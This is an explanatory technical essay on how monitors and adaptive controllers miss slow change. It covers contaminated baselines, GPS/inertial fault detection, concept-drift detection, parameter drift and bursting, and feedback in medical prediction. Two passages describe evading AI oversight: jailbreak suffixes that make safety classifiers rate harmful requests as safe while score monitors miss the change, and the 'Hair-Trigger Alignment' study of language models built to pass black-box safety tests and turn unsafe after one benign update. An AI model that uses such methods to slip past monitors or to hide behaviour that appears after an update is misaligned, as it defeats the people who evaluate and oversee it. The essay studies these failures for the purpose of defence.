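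A natural safeguard is to update the baseline only with measurements that did not set off the alarm. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, tested this by simulating 100,000 charts under each of a range of conditions. Every chart started with 5 or 200 good samples and kept updating until it had received 2,000.

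Updating on good data made false alarm rates much more consistent from chart to chart. Among charts with a single threshold, built from five samples and never updated, the middle 80 percent would average anywhere from 33 to 1,897 samples between false alarms. After updating, that range was 335 to 408. This is a reason not to freeze every baseline, since one frozen too early is a bad baseline.

Shifted samples that passed as normal contaminated the baseline. When the process occasionally shifted by half a standard deviation, single-threshold charts that began with five samples flagged 1.1 percent of the shifted samples, compared with 2.3 percent when an operator could find the cause of each alarm, trace the shift back to its start and remove the earlier bad samples. Contamination also caused false alarms, because healthy samples look wrong against a baseline that has moved toward the fault.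 In the worst case, with large, frequent shifts and a chart based on a weighted average of recent samples, false alarms eventually came every 23 samples on average, rather than every 342 with an operator who could trace the shifts.

Huberts and colleagues recommend updating the baseline when someone can explain the alarms and trace where the trouble began. Otherwise, the right choice depends on the size of the expected shift. A single threshold catches large shifts so reliably that almost no bad data enter the baseline, but it lets small shifts through.

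Their contamination was accidental, but an adversary who supplies part of the data can choose how fast it changes. By the derivation above, a detector that keeps retraining on such data can accept a shift of almost any size if it arrives slowly enough. Limiting how far a few measurements can move the baseline is a better defence than excluding flagged data, because the adversary's data are never flagged. If a tenth of the data lies arbitrarily far above the rest, the mean can move without limit, while the median of bell-curve data moves by only about 0.14 standard deviations. This protection works only while most of the data are sound.

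A system can also contaminate its own baseline, without an adversary or a broken machine. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *DC-Check*, a checklist for building reliable machine learning systems, that a recommendation system influences what its users do, and their behaviour then becomes its new training data. The system's own influence would look normal against a baseline retrained on that behaviour.

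### Slow errors in navigation filters

Aircraft navigation shows the same effect in a system where lives depend on the estimate. Satellite positioning is noisy from moment to moment but accurate over hours. Inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own motion, are smooth but drift. A Kalman filter combines them by predicting each satellite measurement and then correcting its estimate by a fraction of the residual, which navigation engineers call the innovation:

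$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times \text{innovation}$$

The gain *K* has the same role as λ, but the filter recalculates it at every step. A fault in a satellite's clock can cause a steadily growing error in its measured distance. Lee and O'Laughlin explain in *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System* that the filter tends to treat such a slow error as natural motion, so the position estimate drifts with the error.

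In simulations, an aircraft flew at 500 knots with too few good satellites in view for the usual cross-checks, while one satellite's error grew at different rates. At 2 metres per second, the innovation rose far above its normal range. At 0.2 metres per second or less, it hardly went beyond one or two standard deviations, so the slower fault did not show up in the signal meant to reveal it.

Both monitoring methods tested still caught an error in the measured distance to one satellite, growing at 0.1 metres per second, after about 25 minutes. By then the error had reached about 150 metres. One method averages innovations over up to 30 minutes, which lets small residuals add up, as in a CUSUM test. The other runs extra filters in parallel, each excluding one satellite, and compares their position estimates with the main filter's. The fault doesn't affect the filter that excludes the faulty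 satellite, so that filter can serve as a reference.

Detecting the fault had a drawback here as well. With the bad satellite excluded, the remaining satellites were so poorly placed that the second method could guarantee the position only to within 1,700 metres. The limit for this type of landing approach was 555 metres, so the approach would have been unavailable for almost 45 minutes.

Newer systems can do much better. *Multi-Source, Fault-Tolerant, and Robust Navigation Method for Tightly Coupled GNSS/5G/IMU System* adds signals from 5G phone masts, and its detectors caught errors growing at 0.1 metres per second within 42 seconds. This result isn't directly comparable with Lee and O'Laughlin's, because they removed satellites on purpose and assumed the deliberate degradation that affected civilian GPS at the time. Less noise allows a tighter threshold, which can catch errors that grow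 more slowly.

Navigation engineers know their filter's equations, so they can also calculate in advance which slow fault would do the most harm before detection. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) cites work that uses a filter's innovations to compute worst-case rates of fault growth, and work that uses current and past residuals to bound the risk of an undetected fault.

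### Watching a learning model's error rate

The most direct way to monitor a machine learning model is to measure how often it is wrong. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to correct answers, as when spammers change their wording and a filter's old rules stop working. A concept-drift detector checks whether each of the model's answers is right and tracks the error rate.

A common design computes the error rate *p* over the *n* answers so far, along with its standard deviation:

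$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The detector stores the error rate *p* and its standard deviation σ from the point where their sum was lowest, and signals drift when the current sum exceeds the stored *p* plus three times the stored σ. For example, if a model has been wrong on 10 percent of its first 1,000 answers and its error rate suddenly doubles, the detector signals after about 240 more answers. If the error rate instead rises by one percentage point per 1,000 answers, the detector signals only after about 4,900 more, when the model is wrong about 15 percent of the time. The gradual rise takes longer to detect because the detector averages errors over many answers, which reduces noise but also dilutes the increase.

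Continual retraining weakens the signal further. Suppose, as a simplification, that drift adds 0.1 percentage points of error a day and that each night's retraining removes a tenth of the accumulated excess. The excess then follows the moving-baseline equation and settles at one percentage point, too little to trigger the detector in the example. After 100 days, the retrained model is wrong 11 percent of the time, while the original model would have been wrong 20 percent of the time.

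The model still works, and the error rate correctly reflects that, so one could fairly call this a success. But the overseer doesn't learn that conditions have changed, which matters if other systems or decisions depend on the old conditions. Calling it a success also assumes that the labels are right. If a company counts a suggestion as correct because a user accepted it, as in Cursor's simplified reward, neither retraining nor monitoring will detect the mistakes that users accept. A model that gets better at producing plausible mistakes would then show a falling error rate.

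Retraining also means the detector keeps needing a new baseline, because each new version has its own normal error rate. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012), a statistical paper on streams of yes-or-no outcomes, notes that a wrong estimate of the normal rate is most likely when the change comes early, before there are enough observations. A detector that restarts with every release spends much of its time in that early stage, while one that doesn't restart compares the new version with an old version's rate.

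### Shift detection for safety classifiers

Correct labels often arrive late or never, particularly for safety classifiers, which score messages to a chatbot as safe or unsafe, but an operator can still monitor the scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested how well this works with four classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma.

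Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The monitor kept the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference and compared them with an equally long window of recent scores. It measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90 percent of the reference scores but only 50 percent of the recent ones are below 0.2, the gap is at least 0.4. There were 800 runs, with 20 random repetitions for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window lengths.

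The main result is a detection rate of 86.8 percent. The other 13.2 percent of runs failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without any shift set off no alarm. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, but in 106 runs an alarm came before the shift began, on the unshifted stream, or both.

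The shifts were also easy to detect in one important respect. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a perfectly working classifier would have produced a large change in scores. Leong says that the benchmark measures a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A smaller test, closer to a real fault, used 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make one classifier rate harmful requests as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because a fooled classifier's scores look like those for harmless traffic.

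Gradual shifts took longer to detect. For one classifier and reworded prompts, the average delay was 94 prompts when the shift was phased in over 50 prompts, and 210 when it was phased in over 200. In a separate simulation with made-up scores, the window test caught at least 80 percent of cases only once a fifth of the traffic was shifted. A CUSUM test reached the same detection rate with 4 percent of the traffic shifted, but took about 930 prompts.

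#### An adaptation step that did nothing

A second component was designed to adapt after an alarm. It gave each prompt a set of possible labels, meant to contain the right one 90 percent of the time. To maintain that rate after a shift, it gave more weight to the older examples that most resembled the new prompts. It identified them with a simple model trained to tell old prompts from new ones, using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt, a list of up to 4,096 numbers.

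For three of the four classifiers, this failed without raising an error. With so many numbers to work from, the simple model separated old examples from new ones perfectly. No old example resembled the new prompts, so all of them received the same minimum weight, and equal weights amount to no adaptation. Before the shift, Llama Guard's label sets contained the right label 89 percent of the time. On reworded prompts this fell to 17.5 percent, and the adaptation raised it only to 19 percent. Meanwhile, a standard measure of how many examples effectively contribute was at its maximum, which is ordinarily a good sign.

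Compressing each list to 32 numbers largely fixed the problem for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the jailbreak prompts, raising Llama Guard's figure from 55.5 to 88.5 percent. The original problem was a failure to adapt, not a case of masking, but an overseer who saw the alarm followed by a completed adaptation step would have had good reason to think it was resolved.

#### The price of the frozen reference

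The frozen reference kept the monitor from absorbing the shift, but it produced more false alarms on realistic traffic. When Leong tested one classifier on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6 percent.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which brings back the original problem. If the reference always comes from 1,000 prompts earlier, the monitor only tests for change over the last 1,000 prompts, however far the scores have moved in total. Approving each new version of a model by comparing it with the previous one has the same weakness. Recalibration is safer when a person first examines the new traffic and decides that it is harmless. The operator in Huberts and colleagues' simulations had a similar role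 and could explain each alarm before the chart updated.

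## When good performance leaves the true state unidentified

A monitor with a frozen baseline and a full record of every command can still miss a fault, because two very different plants can produce identical measurements under the same controller. Take a plant whose next output depends on its present output and the command:

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t)$$

Here *a* is the factor by which a disturbance would change in one step if left alone, and *b* is the strength of the command's effect. The target is zero, and the controller pushes back in proportion to the output, with *u*(*t*) = −*k y*(*t*). Substituting this into the first equation gives:

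$$y(t+1) = (a - bk)\,y(t)$$

The measurements depend on *a* and *b* only through *a* − *bk*. When *k* = 0.8, this value is 0.5 both for a plant with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5 and for one with *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 1.0. In both plants, every disturbance halves at each step and the controller issues the same commands. Without the controller, a disturbance would shrink by 10 percent a step in the first plant and grow by 30 percent a step in the second.

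Parameters are identifiable if the available data can, in principle, distinguish their true values from others. In this loop, *a* and *b* are not identifiable, because every pair with *a* = 0.5 + 0.8*b* fits the data equally well, no matter how much data is collected.

If a fault turned the first plant into the second, neither the output nor the control effort would show it. But few faults would change *a* and *b* in exactly the proportion that keeps *a* − *bk* the same. A fault usually changes *a* − *bk*, so a monitor can detect it, but an overseer cannot tell what caused the change. If *a* − *bk* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, *a* may have risen to 1.0, which means disturbances would no longer die away without the controller. Or *b* may have fallen to 0.375, which means an actuator has lost a quarter of its strength.

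### When feedback still allows identification

Some feedback loops do reveal the plant. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions for a plant with one command and one measurement. They assumed a fixed, linear, noise-free controller and no signal from outside the loop. Barring exact cancellations, the condition is:

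$$\max(n_f - n_b,\; d + n_g - n_a) \ge 0$$

The plant's next output depends on its last *n<sub>a</sub>* outputs and on *n<sub>b</sub>* commands, which take *d* extra steps to act. The controller uses the present output, *n<sub>g</sub>* past outputs and *n<sub>f</sub>* past commands. In the example, *n<sub>a</sub>* and *n<sub>b</sub>* are 1 and *d*, *n<sub>f</sub>* and *n<sub>g</sub>* are 0, so the left side is −1 and the condition fails.

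If the command took one step longer to act, the condition would hold. The loop would then follow *y*(*t*+1) = *a y*(*t*) − *bk y*(*t*−1), in which the two outputs have separate coefficients. An observer could determine *a* and *bk* from the data and, if they knew *k*, work out *b*. A controller that also used the previous output would have a similar effect.

This method requires knowing the delay and complexity of the plant in advance. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) shows that a plant with more complicated dynamics can produce the same closed-loop data, so no test on the data can establish that the identification was correct.

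Adding a signal *v* from outside the loop is more dependable. The command becomes −*k y* + *v*, and a *v* of 1 moves the next output by 0.5 in the first plant and by 1.0 in the second. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that this works for linear plants under any feedback, as long as every command has its own added signal and the signals vary enough (persistent excitation).

Changing the controller also works, and two settings are enough for a plant with one command and one measurement. If *k* = 0.8 gives a factor of 0.5 and *k* = 0.4 gives 0.7, the only solution is *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5.

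Gustavsson and colleagues also compared two experiments on a fully loaded supertanker in the Indian Ocean. The first ran for 78 minutes without feedback. In the second, a simple autopilot steered for 59 minutes while the experimenters added a disturbance to its rudder commands. The variance of the ship's heading was about a quarter as large in the second experiment, but the two models were similar and about equally accurate. Both contained an unstable mode, so the experimenters could detect the instability even while the autopilot was suppressing it.

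### Estimates that confirm themselves

An adaptive controller may not provide the necessary variation, because it stops changing its settings once its estimate settles. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) explains that exploration then stops and the data can be used to identify only the combined behaviour of the plant and controller. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), the estimation error grows without limit as the controller approaches the optimal one, unless exploratory signals are added.

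Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, proved where such an estimate ends up. A controlled Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend on its current state and the chosen action. Their controller has a finite list of candidate parameter values and a control law φ prepared for each. At every step it picks the candidate that makes the observations so far most probable and applies that candidate's law. If α<sub>0</sub> is the true value, the estimate converges to some α* for which:

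$$p\big(i, j;\, \varphi(\alpha^*),\, \alpha^*\big) = p\big(i, j;\, \varphi(\alpha^*),\, \alpha_0\big)$$

The probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* that α* predicts under its own control law equals the real probability under the same law. The predictions are therefore correct for the actions the controller takes, but α* may differ from α<sub>0</sub>, and its predictions about other actions may be wrong.

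*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recounts a theorem by Mandl (1974), which guarantees that the estimate converges to the truth if the candidate models make different predictions whatever the controller does. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) points out that this condition fails even in simple repeated choices between actions.

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, using whichever of two models is more likely given the results so far. Both models correctly predict that A succeeds 60 percent of the time. For B, one model predicts 50 percent and the other predicts the correct rate, 80 percent. The program starts with B. If the first attempt fails, the 50 percent model becomes more likely, because it gave that failure a probability of 0.5, while the other model gave it 0.2. The program then switches to A. Because both models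 predict the same success rate for A, no later result can correct the mistake. A run of failures after some early successes can have the same effect. The program gets stuck on A in about half of all runs.

Researchers call this incomplete learning. An overseer who compares the program's predictions with its results will find nothing wrong. The overseer also won't notice if B later breaks down, which matters if B is the backup for A.

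The opposite mistake, overestimating B, corrects itself. If B's true rate is 50 percent and the program estimates 80 percent, it keeps choosing B, and the results bring the estimate down. The errors that last are therefore underestimates, and *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* describes the ordinary estimate as inherently biased toward models with lower reward.

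One remedy is forced exploration, such as choosing B once in every 100 trials regardless of the estimate. If B really is the worse action, at 50 percent, this lowers the average success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Another is to bias the estimate in the other direction by choosing the model θ that maximises:

$$L(\theta) \times J(\theta)^{w}$$

*L* is the probability of the observations under the model, *J* is the highest success rate possible under the model, and *w* is a weight that grows slowly. After one failure of B, *L* is 2.5 times as high for the 50 percent model as for the other, but *J* is only 0.6 for the 50 percent model and 0.8 for the other. If *w* is the natural logarithm of the number of trials, the bias outweighs the failure after about 25 trials, and the program tries B again. *Optimistic World Models* applies the same idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which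 a neural network learns by trial and error.

Borkar and Varaiya's theorem applies to Markov chains and assumes a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. Nothing guarantees this for a deployed AI model, so its estimates could be wrong even about the effects of the actions it takes.

### A model that fits only one controller

An unidentified parameter causes trouble when someone uses the model to redesign the controller. Anderson's 2005 paper also gives an example of a model that matches the plant under one controller and fails under another. The two plants from the start of this section can illustrate this too. Suppose an engineer's model has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, while the real plant has *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 1.0. The table shows the factor that multiplies a disturbance at each step.

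| Controller gain *k* | Factor predicted by the model | Real factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

At a gain of 0.8, the model passes every test. If an engineer then lowered the gain to 0.2 to save control effort, they would expect disturbances to shrink by 20 percent a step, but the disturbances would grow by 10 percent. Lowering the gain only to 0.7 would reveal the mismatch while the plant was still stable, and would provide the second equation needed to find the true *a* and *b*. Good predictions under the current controller are therefore weak evidence that a large change of controller is safe.

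### Medical predictions that change their own outcomes

A medical risk model becomes part of a feedback loop when doctors act on its warnings. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records then show 20 flagged patients deteriorating. They would show the same number if the model had got worse, with only 20 of the flagged patients at risk, and treatment had no effect. If *p* is the flagged patients' risk without extra treatment and *e* is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents, we can estimate only *p*(1 − *e*) from the records, just as we could estimate only *a* − *bk* from the plant's data.

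An accurate model can therefore appear to perform poorly. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed while its alerts led to more treatment. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the measured share of bad outcomes that the model had flagged was off by about 40 percent of its true value, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65 percent. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working.

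Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating separately how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both who receives treatment and how patients fare, which nobody can test. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give an accurate measurement without that assumption, but could put those patients at risk.

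A harmful model can also appear to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce its use of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. It reserves the treatment for the patients its model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't get the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it.

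As a hypothetical example, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours and the hospital previously treated everyone. With treatment, six-month survival is 70 percent for slow-growing tumours and 50 percent for fast-growing ones. The new policy withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, which lowers their survival to 30 percent and overall survival from 60 to 50 percent. Meanwhile, the model's AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counted as half. It rises because the policy has widened the survival gap the model predicted between the two groups.

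A rising AUC can also be good news. If the hospital treated nobody before the model arrived and then began treating the patients with the best prospects, a rise would mean that the treatment was helping them. An overseer therefore needs to know what treatment patients received before deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In the same setting, they show that a model whose predicted probabilities are accurate both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, and so was not useful for treatment decisions.

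#### Monitoring the untreated patients

Monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment can avoid this problem, since the alerts did not alter their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this can work if, for example, treatment decisions depend only on the model's prediction and other recorded factors. They developed a CUSUM test for this kind of monitoring.

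The test took longer to detect a change in conditions when doctors relied heavily on the model. In one set of simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50 percent, and the change mainly affected high-risk patients. Few of those patients remained untreated, so the monitor had little data from the group most affected by the change.

Continual retraining also delayed detection. After a large change in how patient characteristics related to outcomes, the median alarm came 80 observations later with retraining than without it. After a smaller change, the alarm sounded in fewer than half the runs, because retraining often restored the model's accuracy first. Feng and colleagues describe the time to an alarm as the result of a competition between monitoring and updating, and see fast updating as a way to extend a model's useful life.

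They found a similar contrast in real hospital records. The test raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they applied it to a fixed model that predicted nausea after surgery. A continually retrained version of the model adapted to the changes and stayed well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks matched the observed rates.

Retraining can also damage a model, because the new data include cases where the model helped prevent a bad outcome. When a patient with dangerous symptoms recovers because of such help, those symptoms look harmless in the data. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and doctors prevented 5 percent of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one round of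 retraining, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged fell from 44 to 27 percent.

The simulation also assumed that neglect harmed 1 percent of the patients the model had correctly rated as low-risk, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. Performance did not fully recover when Vaid and colleagues recorded which patients' care the model had influenced, or when they left those patients out of the training data. Even so, Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that hospitals track everyone affected by a prediction, because nobody can estimate a model's influence without those records.

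### Models that differ only after an update

Language models raise a related problem because different weights can produce the same answers. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ask whether black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, can show that a model will stay aligned after an update. They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones.

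Two versions of a network can produce identical outputs but respond differently to the same training. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights 1 and 1 give the same output as 10 and 0.1 for every input, so no test of the outputs can tell the two versions apart. But if both are trained for one step, with an input of 1, a target of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first version's output moves from 1 to 0.998, while the second's moves from 1 to 0.900.

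Larger networks allow a much more selective version of this effect. Bakman and colleagues split a network's last layer into two and rescale the halves so that the changes cancel out. The network's answers stay exactly the same, but further training now changes them differently. They prove that, for any chosen update data and forbidden answer, some rescaling makes the network give that answer after a single training step, even if the data are harmless and unrelated. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to the size of its hidden layer.

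The proof covers one step of gradient descent on squared error that changes only the last two layers, though Bakman and colleagues expect it to extend to other measures of error. It also excludes some special cases, such as a network that already fits the update data perfectly. The rescaling depends on the update, so the theorem does not imply that a single network would fail under every update. It also does not imply that ordinary training produces such networks.

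To test the idea on language models, the researchers trained versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) to behave well before an update and badly after it. They then updated each model once on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Test | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Fragile model, before | Fragile model, after |
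|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Score for revealing "forgotten" private facts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effect depended on the update's data and step size. Different examples from the same dataset also triggered it, but mathematics problems mostly did not. After an update on mathematics problems, the fragile Llama still responded safely to 92.3 percent of the harmful requests. With the smallest training step they tried, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

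These experiments show that such models can exist, but not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether the problem arises in normal training, though they suggest that milder forms may arise, such as failures after many harmless updates. Their fragile language models also did not match the ordinary ones exactly, so enough testing might have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that anyone building such a model could train it to pass a benchmark's tests.

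The theorem applies only to tests of the model's outputs before the update. An examiner with access to the weights could copy the model, update the copy and test it again, much as an engineer changes a controller's gain to learn about the plant. The second test would reveal a failure only if the examiner chose an update that triggers it and a test that detects it. A developer who tests every new version before release, as Cursor does with Composer, at least tests the model after the update it actually received.

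## How parameters drift unnoticed and then cause sudden failure

If two parameter values fit the data equally well, an estimate can move from one to the other without changing the residual, and a little measurement noise is enough to move it. This parameter drift can go on for a long time while the system performs well. It causes a sudden, temporary failure, called a burst, when the inputs change or the drifting values make the controller unstable.

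### What the inputs must do to prevent drift

Suppose a model predicts a measurement by multiplying each of several signals by its own parameter and adding the results. Engineers call the list of signals the regressor, written φ. It is persistently exciting if some window length *T* and some positive number α satisfy this condition at every starting time *t*:

$$\int_t^{t+T} \varphi(\tau)\,\varphi(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\, d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I$$

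In words, every combination of the parameters must keep affecting the measurements. A measurement at one moment tests only one combination. The integral adds up these tests over the window, and the inequality (*I* is the identity matrix) requires a total of at least α for every combination. The condition applies to every window for as long as the system runs, so one informative period is not enough.

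If two signals both stay at 1, the condition fails. Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount never changes the prediction, so the estimates can drift that way. If the signals are sin *t* and cos *t*, the condition holds because the integral over a full cycle is π for every combination.

According to Hovd and Bitmead's *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, an input made of *m* sine waves can, as a general rule, determine 2*m* parameters, while a constant input can determine only one. *Robust Hybrid Finite-Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation* (2026) describes persistent excitation as necessary and sufficient for exponential convergence under classical gradient descent, which moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) shows that weaker conditions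 can sometimes let the estimates reach the true values.

Engineers can seldom guarantee persistent excitation in a working controller. They choose the target signal, but the regressor also depends on how the plant responds and on the current estimates. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, prove that a varied target ensures only a weaker form of excitation, which depends on where the system starts. Convergence can then be arbitrarily slow. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) notes that adding noise to the commands speeds up convergence but worsens tracking and increases control effort.

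An adaptive controller can track its target well without persistent excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov count this as an advantage because the plant is under control before the controller has learned anything.

### From drift to burst and back

Anderson's 2005 paper explains bursting with a plant that has two unknown parameters:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -c\,y + b\,u$$

When the command *u* is constant, the output settles at *b*/*c* times *u*, so the data reveal only the ratio *b*/*c*. The controller is supposed to make disturbances die away as e<sup>−*dt*</sup>, or in engineers' terms to place the closed-loop pole at −*d*. It calculates the feedback gain it needs from its estimates, as (*d* − *ĉ*)/*b̂*. With that gain, the real plant has its pole at −*c* − *b*(*d* − *ĉ*)/*b̂*. If the estimates have the right ratio, this simplifies to:

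$$\text{pole} = -\frac{b\,d}{\hat b}$$

The table shows what happens when *b* and *c* are both 1 and *d* is 5.

| Estimates *b̂* and *ĉ* | Predicted steady output for *u* = 1 | Feedback gain | Real pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 9 | −10 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 49 | −50 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | −11 | +10 |

Every row fits the constant-input data perfectly. But in the last row the pole is positive, so disturbances grow as e<sup>10*t*</sup>. A disturbance of size 0.001 reaches 1 in about 0.7 seconds.

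The estimates pass close to zero between the fourth and fifth rows. A model with *b̂* = 0 represents a plant that does not respond to commands, so the calculated gain becomes enormous as *b̂* approaches zero. Hovd and Bitmead place the burst here, as the controller makes violent moves because the plant is almost uncontrollable according to its model. The gain also multiplies sensor noise, which makes the problem worse.

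The burst usually ends on its own. Once the command and output are swinging widely, the data no longer depend only on the ratio *b*/*c*, and the estimator can work out both parameters. The estimates return to reasonable values, the controller steadies the plant, and the command becomes constant again. The data then stop being informative, and the drift starts over. An overseer who watches only the output sees a long quiet period, a short failure and a full recovery, which looks much like a passing disturbance.

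Hovd and Bitmead simulated the drift on its own, using a plant whose two parameters were both 0.7 and a constant input with noisy measurements. The estimates soon reached the line of values that give the correct steady output, then wandered along it. Drift can also be slow enough to do no harm for a very long time. In a second simulation, an adaptive controller with five unknown parameters followed a target made of two sine waves, which is enough to determine only four parameters. Over two million samples, the estimates drifted by less than 2 percent, and control was about as good as in a version designed to prevent drift.

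### How small a disturbance can be

In a wide class of estimators, a tiny disturbance can cause an arbitrarily large error. Tsakalis (1997) proved in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that, for any disturbance limit above zero and any value, there is an input and a disturbance within the limit that together drive the estimate to that value.

To prove this, let the true relation be *y* = *w*θ\* + *d*, where *w* is the input, θ\* the true parameter and *d* the disturbance. Pick a false value θ<sub>0</sub> and an input so small that *w*(θ<sub>0</sub> − θ\*) is within the disturbance limit. If the disturbance equals that quantity, the measurement becomes *y* = *w*θ<sub>0</sub>, which is what a plant with the parameter θ<sub>0</sub> would produce with no disturbance. Any estimator that finds the true parameter from clean, persistently exciting data must therefore converge to θ<sub>0</sub>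 here.

For example, suppose the true parameter is 1, the input is 0.01 and the disturbance is 0.04. The output is 0.05, which is 5 times the input, so the estimate tends to 5. If the estimate starts at the correct value, the residual starts at 0.04 and shrinks to zero as the estimate gets worse. When the input later rises to 1 and the disturbance stops, the model predicts 5, the output is 1, and the error jumps to 4.

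With a simple gradient rule and a learning rate of 1 per second, the estimate drifts slowly, taking about 2.8 hours to cover the first 63 percent of the distance. After the input rises, the same rule brings the error below 0.1 in under four seconds. An alarm set to sound when the error exceeds 0.1 would stay silent for hours, sound for those few seconds and stop.

Reducing the disturbance doesn't make the burst smaller. A disturbance of 0.004 with an input of 0.001 leads to the same estimate of 5 and the same error of 4, but takes a hundred times as long. Tsakalis shows that the worst possible burst depends on the size of the input and the range of values the estimate may take, and barely on the disturbance. However, these worst cases need an input and a disturbance that fit each other, and the proof doesn't establish how often that would happen by accident.

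A constant input of 0.01 meets the literal definition of persistent excitation for a single parameter, but it does not protect this example because the excitation also has to be strong compared with the disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise a theorem that, for one class of adaptive controllers, all signals stay bounded if the excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance.

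#### When the plant moves instead of the estimate

Tsakalis also covers the case in which the true parameter changes but the estimate stays the same. Suppose the input is zero while the parameter slowly moves from 1 to 5. The output is zero throughout, so the estimate remains at 1. When the input returns to 1, the model predicts 1 and the plant produces 5, again an error of 4.

This case matters more to an overseer because the change in the plant is a fault. For example, a heating pump may corrode over the summer. While the heating is off, no monitor can detect the corrosion from temperature records, because they contain no information about the pump. Dead zones, which stop an estimator from reacting to small errors, can limit bursts when the plant is constant, but they don't help here.

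#### A disturbance that hides a bad controller

Drift in an adaptive controller can also change the stability of the loop. Tsakalis simulated a plant that followed *dy*/*dt* = *u* + *d*, where the command *u* was the sum of the target signal and a learned multiple of the output. The correct multiple was −1. During a quiet phase of 85 time units, the target signal was small, and a disturbance of at most 0.5 acted as −5 times the output. This drove the learned multiple toward +4, because −5 and +4 add up to the correct −1. The plant behaved correctly as long as the disturbance lasted.

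In the next phase the disturbance stopped and the target signal grew. By then the controller amplified every deviation, which made the output burst. The bursts returned at the start of each busy phase and did not die out over repeated cycles. Tsakalis built this disturbance on purpose, so the simulation shows that such bursts are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

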